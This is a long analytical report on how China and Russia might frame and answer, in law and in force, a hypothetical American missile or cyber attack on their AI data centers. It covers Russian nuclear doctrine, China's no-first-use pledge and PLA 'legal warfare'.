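Russia has a weaker legal complaint about being denied technology than China does. States that impose controls to weaken Russia's invasion can argue that they are taking countermeasures against a serious breach of the Charter, even if the controls would otherwise violate trade rules. Lawyers still disagree about whether states that are not the direct victim may do this. China can argue that its AI research has broken no rule.

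### From export controls to a physical attack

Beijing's claim that refusing to sell it chips is unlawful may make it more likely to respond to the bombing of a data center with something close to war. Chinese leaders have told their public that advanced technology is a matter of national security, and Chinese law gives the armed forces a role in protecting development. Beijing has also complained so loudly about losing rented computing that it would find it hard to treat the destruction of its own as a minor incident.

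Export controls may also make a strike more damaging. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips freely or rent enough of them abroad, each large data center in China becomes harder to replace.

Past cases suggest that this language prepares an argument more than it signals a use of force. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry invoked sovereignty, security and development interests, and China then extended its pause on mineral controls. Chinese officials use this phrase in many disputes, from arms sales to Taiwan to sanctions on individual companies, so it is a poor guide to how far they will go. Russia has used stronger language. In March 2022 Putin called Western sanctions "akin to a declaration of war", but Russia did not attack the countries that imposed them.

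China also would not need a right to development to justify responding to an attack on its soil. In 1969, long before Xi extended national security to technology, it said that a raid on its strategic sites would be war. Estimates of how China would respond to a bombing should therefore rest mainly on statements like that one and on the damage done, and only a little on its complaints about chips.

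China's complaints about chip controls would be more useful to it after an attack. If American bombs destroyed a Chinese data center, Chinese diplomats could list each round of controls as an earlier stage of the same campaign, much as they counted border incidents before China invaded Vietnam in 1979. No number of trade restrictions amounts to an armed attack, and even the textbook passage on a political first shot requires a violation of sovereignty and territory. But the list could persuade other governments that the United States had always wanted to keep China behind, and that its stated aim of protecting humanity from superintelligence was an excuse.

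## When an attack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response

Russia's published list of situations in which it might use nuclear weapons includes one that concerns damage to infrastructure. President Vladimir Putin approved the current version by decree on November 19, 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published the official English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The document doesn't mention AI, so what follows about AI programs is inference. China has no comparable list, only a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

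### Dangers and conditions

Paragraph 15 of the Russian doctrine lists ten "military risks" that Russia wants its nuclear forces to deter. They include missile defenses, hypersonic weapons, attack drones, expanding alliances, and large exercises near Russia's borders, but not a rival's AI program. Pyotr Topychkanov, a Russian specialist in a panel by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, notes that these risks are not in themselves reasons to use nuclear weapons.

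Paragraphs 18 and 19 of Russia's nuclear doctrine list the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Russia changed several of these conditions in 2024, as Simon Saradzhyan shows in a comparison for Harvard's Belfer Center.

| Paragraph 19 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | The same |
| (b) | Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
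| (c) | Attack on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the nuclear forces' response | The same |
| (d) | Conventional aggression against Russia "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | Conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| (e) | No such condition | Reliable data that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons has crossed Russia's border |

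None of these conditions makes a nuclear response automatic. The president decides, and paragraph 5 calls nuclear use "an extreme and compelled measure".

Most specialists think the new wording on conventional aggression lowers the threshold. *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces the earlier, stricter wording to 2010 and finds that the new text resembles Russia's 2000 doctrine, written when its conventional forces were also weak. As late as October 2023, Putin said he saw no need for a change. Minic attributes the revision to Russia's losses in Ukraine, its fear of a wider war with NATO, and American permission for Ukraine to strike Russian territory.

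Oleg Krivolapov suggests instead that the new phrase probably clarifies what a threat to the state's existence always meant. That is hard to accept, because a state can lose a province and still exist.

Russia has not defined "critical". Pronedra, a Russian news site, points out that the published text gives no scale of damage or number of incidents for measuring it. It is also unclear which land counts as Russian territory. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) ask in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* whether Russia's "territories" include the Ukrainian regions it has annexed.

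### What counts as disrupting the nuclear forces

Paragraph 19(c) is the condition most relevant to sabotage. In the Foreign Ministry's English translation, it covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure", but only if disabling that infrastructure would disrupt the nuclear forces' response.

Other translations are narrower than the Russian. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an unofficial translation from the US Naval War College, for example, has "a strike by an adversary". The Russian noun, *vozdeistvie*, means an effect or influence on something. Russian officers use it for artillery fire, electronic jamming and information operations, so a cyberattack could fall within the Russian wording.

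The clause looks wider in the 2024 doctrine than in the 2020 one only because the English translation changed. English versions of the 2020 doctrine use the word "attack".

The clause also covers actions that affect infrastructure without disabling it, as long as losing that infrastructure would disrupt a nuclear response. Malware that only slowed a command network could therefore qualify. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in 2018 that a government might mistake even spying on its command networks for preparations to disable them.

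The United States, like Russia, has made such a threat. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the country to use nuclear weapons.

### Three possible targets

If an attacker destroyed a commercial data center where a company such as Yandex trains language models, paragraph 19(c) would not apply unless the nuclear forces depended on the data center. Moscow might call the strike an attack on its technological sovereignty, but losing one company's computers would hardly be a critical threat to the state's sovereignty.

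The choice of weapon could matter more than the target. A ballistic missile aimed at the data center would meet the condition in paragraph 19(a), which does not distinguish between nuclear and conventional warheads. A large wave of bombers or cruise missiles would meet the condition in 19(e) once it crossed the border. Russian commanders might not know what the weapons were carrying or where they were going until they hit. Data poisoning or a bomb planted by an insider would not create that uncertainty.

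A military AI center that plans supply routes or picks targets for drones is a "military" site, but it meets only half of the test in 19(c), because Russia could still launch its nuclear missiles without it. However, an attacker might be wrong about what the center does. If the same computers also processed data from early-warning satellites, destroying them could disrupt the nuclear forces' response, and Russia has no reason to tell outsiders which computers do this work.

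The clearest case is an attack on an AI system tied to nuclear command. If the system helped Russia detect incoming missiles or transmit launch orders, attacking it with bombs or code would fit 19(c). A saboteur trying only to stop a race to superintelligence would have no reason to attack such a system, but might reach it by accident through a shared network or supplier.

The law of self-defense might prohibit a nuclear response even where the doctrine permits one, because the response must be proportionate. A nuclear strike hardly seems proportionate to the loss of a commercial data center.

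### When allies take part

Few countries would attack a Russian AI program on their own. Under paragraph 10, Russia treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance. Under paragraph 11, it treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the "participation or support" of a nuclear state as a joint attack by both. If Poland bombed a Russian data center using American intelligence, Russia could therefore hold the United States and all of NATO responsible. Krivolapov thinks paragraph 10 is probably meant to stop a NATO member from sending troops and calling it a private initiative.

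These two paragraphs apply only to "aggression", which the doctrine does not define. They increase the number of states Russia might blame, but they don't lower the threshold for nuclear use, which is set in paragraphs 18 and 19. Russia could say that covert sabotage by one member of an alliance was aggression by all of them, but its doctrine would still require one of the conditions in paragraph 19 before allowing nuclear use.

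Under paragraph 11, Russia would treat a nuclear state that only supported another country's aggression as a joint attacker. This also goes further than the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which arming rebels did not count as an armed attack.

### The doctrine and Ukraine's attacks

Ukraine has tested these words more than anyone. Its troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and on November 19, the day the new doctrine took effect, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, agreed that such strikes could lead to a nuclear response. Two days later Russia launched a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but the one Russia launched carried conventional warheads.

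PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) observes that the ATACMS attacks only seemed to meet the condition on ballistic missiles. Russian planners had long understood that condition to mean a major attack on their nuclear arsenal and leadership, not a few short-range missiles. This reading is sensible, but it is based on Russian military thinking, and the doctrine's text sets no minimum number of missiles.

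Ukraine has also attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024, when the 2020 doctrine was still in force, a Ukrainian drone damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20.

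According to Minic, Moscow told the Trump administration that Russia would have to respond to the operation and spoke of a risk of "nuclear confrontation". American officials quickly distanced themselves from the operation. Russia's Defense Ministry called it a terrorist attack, and Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

The bombers were important military equipment, but losing some of them would not have stopped Russia from responding to a nuclear attack. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with only about 200 at bomber bases and the rest on land-based missiles and submarines. Russia could therefore refrain from a nuclear response without contradicting 19(c). The radar is a better test because it warns of incoming missiles, but Russia has other radars and satellites that do this too.

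Since then Russia has treated much of the drone damage as a failure to protect infrastructure. ABC News' *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026) reports that the government can now take temporary control of critical infrastructure if private owners fail to defend or repair it.

This record suggests that a nuclear response to the bombing of one commercial data center is very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about how Russia would respond to an American attack, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia could punish Ukraine by other means. Russia has never had to decide how to respond to an open attack on its territory by American forces.

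Russian leaders might also use nuclear weapons in situations their doctrine does not cover. Saradzhyan notes that Putin reportedly considered doing so in late 2022 to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive inside Ukraine's 1991 borders, although the doctrine then in force did not provide for nuclear use there. American intelligence reportedly put the chances at 50 percent.

### Are the thresholds only signals?

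Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor, called the 2024 revision "a signaling exercise" meant to frighten Western audiences into dropping their support for Ukraine. William Alberque, a former arms control official at NATO, called the document a propaganda tool that lets the president use nuclear weapons whenever he decides to. *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* (Starchak 2024) argues that lower thresholds are harder to believe. If Russia says it might use nuclear weapons over the loss of territory and then loses some without doing so, its enemies will push further to find the real limit.

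Prokhor Tebin, a Russian military analyst, responds that the ambiguity is deliberate because it makes an adversary's planning harder and leaves Russia's leaders free to choose. He says the United States does the same. The American wording is vaguer than Russia's. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) quotes the Biden administration's 2022 policy, which reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" in defense of the vital interests of the United States or its allies and partners.

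Both sides are partly right. Russia clearly published the doctrine to influence other governments, but the risk it describes can still be real. Starchak's criticism is strongest on territory, where Ukraine has defied Russia's threats without provoking a nuclear response. It is weaker on nuclear command, because no one has seriously damaged Russia's ability to retaliate, and a state has much more reason to use nuclear weapons before it loses that ability than after it loses a border district.

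#### Statements in 2026

Russia does not appear to have revised the doctrine in 2026. On October 1, Putin said it was essential to ensure that weapons of mass destruction were never used (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026).

Dmitry Medvedev took a harsher line in a law journal article that November. According to a summary by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he cited the 2024 decree as the version in force and argued that Ukraine and its Western supporters had already created situations in which the decree permits a nuclear strike, though events had not yet made one directly necessary. He also called the invasion of Ukraine a preventive measure under Article 51.

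TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia’s preemptive nuclear strike* reports Medvedev's claim that a massive non-nuclear air attack could justify a "preemptive" nuclear strike if it might cause man-made, environmental or social catastrophes. He uses "preemptive" loosely, since such a strike would come after an attack had begun. He also combines two separate parts of the doctrine, because environmental and social catastrophes appear only in paragraph 15, among the dangers. Medvedev often makes threats, but he would not make the decision to launch a nuclear strike.

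Medvedev's legal argument relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. Medvedev concludes in TASS's *International law does not prohibit use of nuclear arms* that their use would break no international rule. That overstates the opinion, because the judges also said that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The passage he cites supports Russia's 2020 threshold much better than the present one, since a state can face a critical threat to its territorial integrity without its survival being at risk.

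### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. It repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, promising not to use them first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promised unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against countries without nuclear weapons or against nuclear-weapon-free zones.

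Taken literally, China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response to the bombing of any Chinese data center. It also rules out a nuclear response to a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles, though foreign analysts doubt the pledge most in that case. In the 2000s some Chinese strategists wanted an exception for such attacks, but a 2015 study by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that the government had kept the pledge without one.

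A 2004 textbook for China's missile force discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy threatens conventional attacks on nuclear facilities. That passage may describe how to frighten an enemy rather than when to fire. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system. No published Chinese policy confirms this estimate.

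China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is more credible than its critics say, because China has repeated it for over sixty years and long kept a small arsenal consistent with it. But no one has ever destroyed Chinese nuclear weapons in a conventional attack, so it is unclear whether China would keep the pledge after one. An attacker might also destroy nuclear weapons by mistake, since some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Attacking a military AI center that supported both nuclear and conventional missile units would carry a similar risk, because an attacker trying to weaken the conventional units could also weaken the nuclear ones.

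Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump reaffirmed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Neither that principle nor China's pledge rules out a conventional war. If another country bombed a Chinese data center, China could retaliate with conventional missiles without breaking its pledge.

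## Law as an instrument of conflict in Chinese military doctrine

China's and Russia's statements on sovereignty and force help predict their conduct only if the two governments act on them. Leaders might instead decide what to do first and look for a legal argument afterwards. Critics who suspect China of this have unusual evidence, because the PLA teaches its officers, and has published textbooks on, how to use law as a weapon.

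### The Three Warfares

Legal warfare is one of the PLA's "Three Warfares". The other two are public opinion warfare, which uses news, films and books to shape what people think at home and abroad, and psychological warfare, which is meant to weaken an enemy's will and disrupt its decisions. PLA writers expect the three to support one another. For example, if China accuses an enemy of war crimes, its media can broadcast the accusation, and enemy officers may start to hesitate.

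The PLA formally adopted the Three Warfares on December 5, 2003, in revised regulations on political work, the system through which the Communist Party keeps control of the armed forces. The regulations made the PLA's General Political Department responsible for the concept, according to Cheng's *Winning Without Fighting* (2012), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In 2005 the Central Military Commission approved detailed guidelines that brought the Three Warfares into training but has not published them, as Elsa Kania notes in the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* (2016).

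The 2010 revision of the regulations widened the scope of the Three Warfares, according to the Taiwanese officer Chen (2011) in *2010年共軍修頒「政工條例」之研究* ("A Study of the PLA's 2010 Revision of Its Political Work Regulations"). China revised the regulations again in February 2021. Chen and Zhuang (2021) did not have the full text when they wrote *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」* ("Interpreting the PLA's 2021 Revision"), but they suspected that "cognitive warfare", a newer term with much the same meaning as the Three Warfares, would matter in practice even if the regulations left it out. The PLA has also withheld the full text of other recent regulations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*.

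Outsiders therefore depend mostly on textbooks, which, as Kania cautions, are not official doctrine.

### What legal warfare is for

*Legal Warfare: 100 Cases* is a 619-page training text that the PLA's press published in 2004 and a US Air Force institute translated in May 2026. The Washington Times (2026) quotes it as teaching that legal warfare "is not simply aimed at achieving legal victory" and must help secure military victory. According to the book, law can't kill an enemy but can make one fight less well.

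The National Defense University's 2015 textbook gives officers four principles, in Kania's translation: treat national interests as "the highest standard", respect the basic principles of the law, center legal work on military operations, and use legal rules flexibly. An officer following these principles could not simply invent law, but if the law and the national interest conflicted, the first principle would favor the national interest.

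China begins preparing a legal basis before a war starts. PLA writers consider this as important as preparing the physical battlefield, according to Cheng. China passes laws that would justify an operation, publicizes them abroad, and trains legal scholars whose opinions will carry weight in other countries.

PLA writers distinguish several ways to use legal accusations against an opponent. In "legal deterrence", China warns an enemy that it is watching for violations of the law of armed conflict. A "legal strike" is a direct accusation that the enemy has broken the law, and a "legal counterattack" exposes the enemy's legal arguments as distorted. *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases* gives an example from 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen. Beijing declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, demanded that American ships ask permission to enter it, and accused the United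 States of illegally occupying Taiwan.

China must also justify its own actions, as it did when it called its wars of 1962 and 1979 self-defensive counterattacks. In a 2006 newspaper interview that Cheng quotes, a Chinese specialist in military law said that legal warfare includes arguing for one's own side "in cases where there are also violations of the law". The specialist thus described defending illegal conduct as a normal part of legal warfare, but one researcher's definition doesn't prove that Chinese leaders knowingly make false claims.

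Legal warfare is also meant to limit the help that third states give the enemy. PLA writers say that early legal moves can weaken an opposing coalition and win international sympathy. The detailed scenarios come mostly from American analysts, and are plausible forecasts rather than known Chinese plans. Cheng suggests that lawsuits in American courts could delay an intervention, and that Japanese support for US forces could be challenged under Japan's pacifist constitution. Smith (2025), in *Chinese Lawfare in Conflict*, expects China to use legal arguments to delay outside powers until it has taken what it wants.

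### The Anti-Secession Law

China's preparations over Taiwan are the best-documented example. In March 2005 its legislature passed the Anti-Secession Law, which requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would entail secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted. The government and the Central Military Commission decide when one of these conditions has been met.

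The law gives China no new rights against other countries, but it would let Chinese leaders say they had no choice. Cheng expects them to argue this in a war over Taiwan and to call the war a domestic matter. The law can also be read as a warning meant to prevent a war, since most of its other articles are about peaceful contacts and negotiation. Its conditions are too vague for Taiwan to know exactly what would trigger an attack.

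Later measures target individuals. In June 2024 China issued guidelines that allow courts to try supporters of Taiwanese independence in their absence and, in the gravest cases, to sentence them to death. In October 2025 police in the Chinese city of Chongqing began investigating Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) judges that Beijing intensified its legal pressure on Taiwan that year. Chinese police can't arrest anyone in Taiwan, so for now such cases mainly frighten people and make travel riskier for them.

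### China's view of Western practice

PLA writers say they learned much of this by studying the United States, which they regard as one of the leading practitioners of legal warfare. In their account, Washington used UN resolutions to build a coalition against Iraq in 1991. In 1999 it called the bombing of Yugoslavia lawful because NATO carried it out. Before invading Iraq in 2003, it presented Iraq as the violator of UN resolutions and threatened Iraqi generals with prosecution if they used weapons of mass destruction.

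PLA writers think Iraq won the legal contest in 2003 because it helped prevent the United States from getting the Security Council's approval. This did Iraq little good, because years of American public opinion warfare had made Saddam Hussein so unpopular that no country would openly support him. The PLA writers concluded that legal warfare can't decide a war by itself and needs military power behind it.

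Chinese analysts' criticism of the 2003 invasion of Iraq is fair, but they treat very different cases as examples of the same technique. In 1991, China let the UN resolution pass by abstaining, and the United States had the authorization that the UN Charter requires instead of arguing that it needed none. Smith thinks Chinese analysts may be assuming that Americans, like them, see law as a tool that governments use on others.

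### Whether the concept is distinctive

American officers also write about using law in war, which they usually call "lawfare". Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who popularized the word, defines it neutrally as using or misusing law in place of ordinary military means. In one American example he gives, the United States signed a contract during the war in Afghanistan to buy up commercial satellite images of the country, which kept them from its enemies.

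Scholars who think China is different point to how it organizes legal warfare. Smith notes that the United States has no formal doctrine of lawfare. According to Cheng, American writers worry mostly about insurgents who exploit the law of armed conflict, and American diplomats make the country's legal case without necessarily coordinating with the military. The PLA puts legal warfare under a unified command and teaches it as a form of combat.

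Others doubt that the label explains much. Mattis (2018), in *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*, objects to using it as shorthand for everything Beijing does to influence foreigners. The law professor Jacques deLisle told a congressional committee that Chinese abuse of American courts can happen, but that such cases are often hard to separate from other lawsuits. The critics of Chinese lawfare also have a professional interest in the subject. According to a post listed on the Lieber Institute's *Choice of Law in the Laws of War*, lawyers and people connected to military and government legal offices drive the research.

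The PLA's organization does seem distinctive, but its arguments are ordinary, since nearly every government that goes to war says that it is obeying the law and its enemy is not. The textbooks are also weaker evidence about Chinese diplomats than about Chinese officers. Cheng says that legal disputes outside a military context are not legal warfare, which would exclude most of what the Foreign Ministry says about sovereignty. Other analysts define legal warfare more broadly. *China’s Application of the ‘Three Warfares’ in the South China Sea* (2019) describes Chinese information warfare as continuous through peace, crisis and war.

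Russia does not appear to have published an equivalent doctrine. Its 2014 military doctrine says that modern conflicts combine force with political, economic, informational and other non-military measures, but does not list law among them. Yet Russia has prepared legal arguments just as deliberately, for example by giving passports to South Ossetians and by recognizing Donetsk and Luhansk days before the 2022 invasion. These actions are stronger evidence of using law as an instrument of conflict than anything written in a Chinese textbook.

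### Tests of sincerity

People who follow a manual on using legal arguments may still believe those arguments, just as a defense lawyer may plan every word of a speech and still think the client is innocent. A government's conduct is better evidence of what it believes, particularly when it obeys a rule to its own disadvantage, applies the rule to its friends, or keeps to it after its interests have changed.

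#### Costly compliance

China lost the South China Sea arbitration in 2016. Three years later the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at a Washington think tank, compared China's conduct with eleven parts of the ruling. It found that China was complying with two and not complying with eight, and that China's position on the other was too unclear to judge.

China has a better record of complying with trade rulings. Timothy Webster's *Paper Compliance* (2014) found that China generally changed the rules at issue after losing cases at the World Trade Organization, though the new rules did not always change much in practice. The difference may have more to do with enforcement than belief. A country that wins a trade case can retaliate with tariffs, while the Philippines had no comparable way to make China comply.

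China has also given up land. Taylor Fravel, an American political scientist, counted 23 Chinese territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China offered compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the disputed territory. China showed restraint in these cases, but Fravel explains it mainly by the leadership's need for cooperative neighbors when it faced unrest at home, rather than by respect for law.

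Other great powers also fail this test. The United States rejected the *Nicaragua* judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with it.

#### Consistency against friends

China called the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 a clear violation of the UN Charter. It has not said the same about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and abstained when the Security Council voted on it. This difference is the clearest sign that China's judgments depend partly on who is using force. Such selectivity is not unique to China, since many American allies avoided calling the 2025 strikes on Iran unlawful.

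But China has not recognized Russia's annexations in Ukraine or the independence of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the two Georgian regions that Russia recognized in 2008. This is some evidence that China means what it says about territorial integrity, although its fear of Taiwanese independence would also give it a selfish reason to take this position.

#### Inconvenient positions

Russia failed this test when it changed its position on secession. In 2009, when the International Court of Justice was considering Kosovo's declaration of independence, Russia argued that a people could secede only in truly extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack by its own state that threatened its existence. Nothing of the kind had happened in Crimea when Vladimir Putin cited the Kosovo case to justify annexing it in 2014. China also argued against a right to secede in 2009 and has kept to that view, which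 still serves its interests.

China has been less consistent at sea. Cheng reports that China says foreign navies need a coastal state's approval to operate within 200 nautical miles of its shore. But in 2014 it sent a surveillance ship within that distance of Hawaii and called this lawful. Cheng adds that China claimed wide sea rights for parts of the Spratlys while denying that Okinotori, a tiny Japanese outcrop, was an island with such rights. He also contrasts China's objection to American naval activity in the Yellow Sea with its own passage through Japan's Miyako Strait, but this example is weaker because sailing through a strait differs from holding exercises near another country's coast.

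#### What the studies can establish

Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, argues in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that China accepts some parts of the international system, rejects others and tolerates the rest. This fits the record better than claiming that China always or never believes its legal arguments. But none of these studies directly measures what Chinese leaders believe about the use of force, and China has not fought a major war since 1979 that could test those beliefs.

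In *Is International Law International?* (2017), Anthea Roberts found that Chinese legal scholars overwhelmingly supported their government on the South China Sea arbitration, as Russian scholars did on Crimea. They may have been sincere or afraid to disagree, so their views don't settle the matter either.

Inconsistent conduct can also have a sincere explanation. Smith, drawing on earlier research, suggests that the Communist Party has no real concept of equal sovereign states. If so, Chinese leaders might believe in sovereignty and still think a great power is entitled to more of it. That is a sweeping claim about a large government, and it conflicts with China's endorsement of sovereign equality in its declarations with Russia.

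A better test of Beijing's sincerity about sovereignty would be whether it called Russian sabotage of an AI program in a third country unlawful. Its response to an attack on a Chinese AI laboratory would reveal little, because China would have every reason to defend its own sovereignty whether or not it believed in the principle.

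## How Beijing and Moscow would each answer

In September 2026, Chinese commentators had reason to consider an American attack on their country's data centers. A week earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report examines how competition between the United States and China might change if either built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at many kinds of tasks.

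Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the report, then said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy and spying to bombing Chinese data centers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) ("US Think Tank Lists 'Bombing China's AI Data Centers' as an Option"). Stokes acknowledged the danger of escalation, and his report also recommends AI diplomacy with Beijing.

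### What Chinese commentators said

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an angry Chinese response in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The writer warns that the world's digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. The commentary doesn't mention Article 51 or self-defense.

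Hu Xijin, a former editor of the same newspaper who no longer holds an official post, went much further on social media. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that he wanted China to treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. In response, he wanted China to strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and then targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he was trying to prevent a war by showing resolve.

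Other writers were calmer. A piece on the overseas Chinese news site Huaqiao argued that competition over technology is no reason to declare war and that such threats violate the basic norms of international relations. A headline from the broadcaster Kankan News quoted an AI expert who saw the talk as a sign that the United States was rattled.

Chinese officials do not seem to have answered Stokes directly. Xinhua's summary of a Defense Ministry briefing three weeks later covers other subjects, but it is selective. In July, before the CNAS report, a ministry spokesman opposed "weaponizing" AI and starting a new arms race over it, according to Xinhua. Defense Minister Dong Jun kept the same general tone on September 16 when he called for international cooperation on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

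None of these reactions appears to address MAIM by name. Hendrycks and Khoja say that "we should assume" Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American analysts do. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing accepts sabotage as a normal part of deterrence.

Russia's views are even less clear. Stokes was writing about China, so Moscow had no particular reason to reply, and its silence would be little evidence of its views. Russia's answer has to be inferred from its responses to other attacks.

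### One attack, two versions

Suppose the United States attacks an AI training center deep inside China, and then a similar one in Russia. In each case, a company runs the center with state money, and the center does no work for the country's nuclear forces or for Russia's war in Ukraine.

In the first version, a dozen conventional cruise missiles destroy the building and kill twenty employees. Washington announces the strike the same day and claims self-defense, saying the center was about to produce a superintelligence that would leave the United States at its rival's mercy.

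In the second version, hackers enter the center's network and secretly alter the training code. The model performs badly and the company loses months of work, but no equipment breaks and nobody gets hurt. Washington won't say whether it was responsible. Its lawyers argue that such an operation would break no rule because it falls below the threshold of force.

In both versions, Washington then adds the protective argument that nobody could have controlled the system and that stopping it protected everyone, including the people building it.

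This addition would cause Washington trouble because the self-defense argument assumes that the Chinese or Russian government could direct the superintelligence against the United States, while the protective argument assumes that it couldn't. An American lawyer could say that either outcome would be a disaster, but a Chinese or Russian diplomat would ask which danger the missile strike was meant to prevent.

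In the cyber version, a saboteur who argues that the operation was protective comes close to admitting responsibility. The saboteur also reveals an intent to stop the program, which makes the operation look more like coercion than an anonymous fault in the code would.

Every answer in the table is an inference from the statement or past conduct cited in its cell. The last row gives the claim Washington would most likely quote back.

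| | China, missiles | China, cyber | Russia, missiles | Russia, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal label | Aggression and an armed attack, as in the 1969 warning about raids on strategic sites | Violation of sovereignty, as in the 2021 paper on cyberspace | Aggression and an armed attack, as Russia said of the 2026 attack on Iran | Terrorism or sabotage, as after the Nord Stream explosions |
| Answer to the first argument | China had attacked nobody, and urgent threats belong before the Security Council, as in the 2005 position paper | Entering the network was unlawful even if nothing broke, as in the 2021 paper | Washington has proved neither a weapon nor a plan to use it, as in Russia's comparisons of Iran with Iraq | Sovereignty and non-interference apply online, as in Russia's 2021 submission to the UN |
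| Answer to the protective argument | A pretext for interfering in internal affairs, as over Kosovo | A pretext for holding China back, as in its complaints about chip controls | No motive can justify aggression, as over Kosovo | Washington has not proved the danger, as over Iraq |
| Forum | Emergency Security Council meeting, as after the embassy bombing | Technical report and a protest to the US embassy, as in the 2022 university case | Emergency Council meeting and a draft resolution, as over Kosovo and Syria | Criminal case and a request for a UN inquiry, as after Nord Stream |
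| Response it would claim a right to | Self-defense under Article 51, as in 1979, without nuclear weapons | "Lawful and reasonable measures", as in the 2021 paper, probably short of force | Self-defense under Article 51, as in 2022, with a nuclear warning | Countermeasures, which Russia endorsed in 2026 for seized assets |
| Past claim quoted back | Many small provocations justified invading Vietnam (1979) | Clues in hacking tools do not prove that China was responsible | Conflict in Ukraine was "only a matter of time" (2022) | Existing law does not apply automatically online (2026) |

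The labels in the missile columns are the predictions most likely to be right. Missiles that destroy a building and kill its staff would be a use of force under almost any reading of the law. Both governments have also described smaller or more distant attacks in similar terms.

Washington could use the 1979 quotation against China by listing years of Chinese hacking, including the Volt Typhoon intrusions that China denies, and saying that it too had run out of patience. China would have to explain why hundreds of border incidents could add up to an armed attack when intrusions into American power and water networks could not. Its best answer is that people died on the border in 1978, although the casualty figures came from China itself.

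#### What China would do after a missile strike

China would almost certainly claim self-defense, but no one can confidently predict how it would use that right. In 1969 it threatened total resistance and then opened talks. In 1999, after a bombing that Washington called an accident, it protested and negotiated over compensation. Hu, by contrast, would have China strike the American mainland.

Timing would also be a legal problem for China. It would respond after the missiles had landed, and force used after an attack is over looks like a reprisal unless more attacks are coming. Washington might help Beijing's case, because a government practicing MAIM has to warn that it will strike again if the program resumes. China could present that warning to the Security Council as proof that the danger was continuing.

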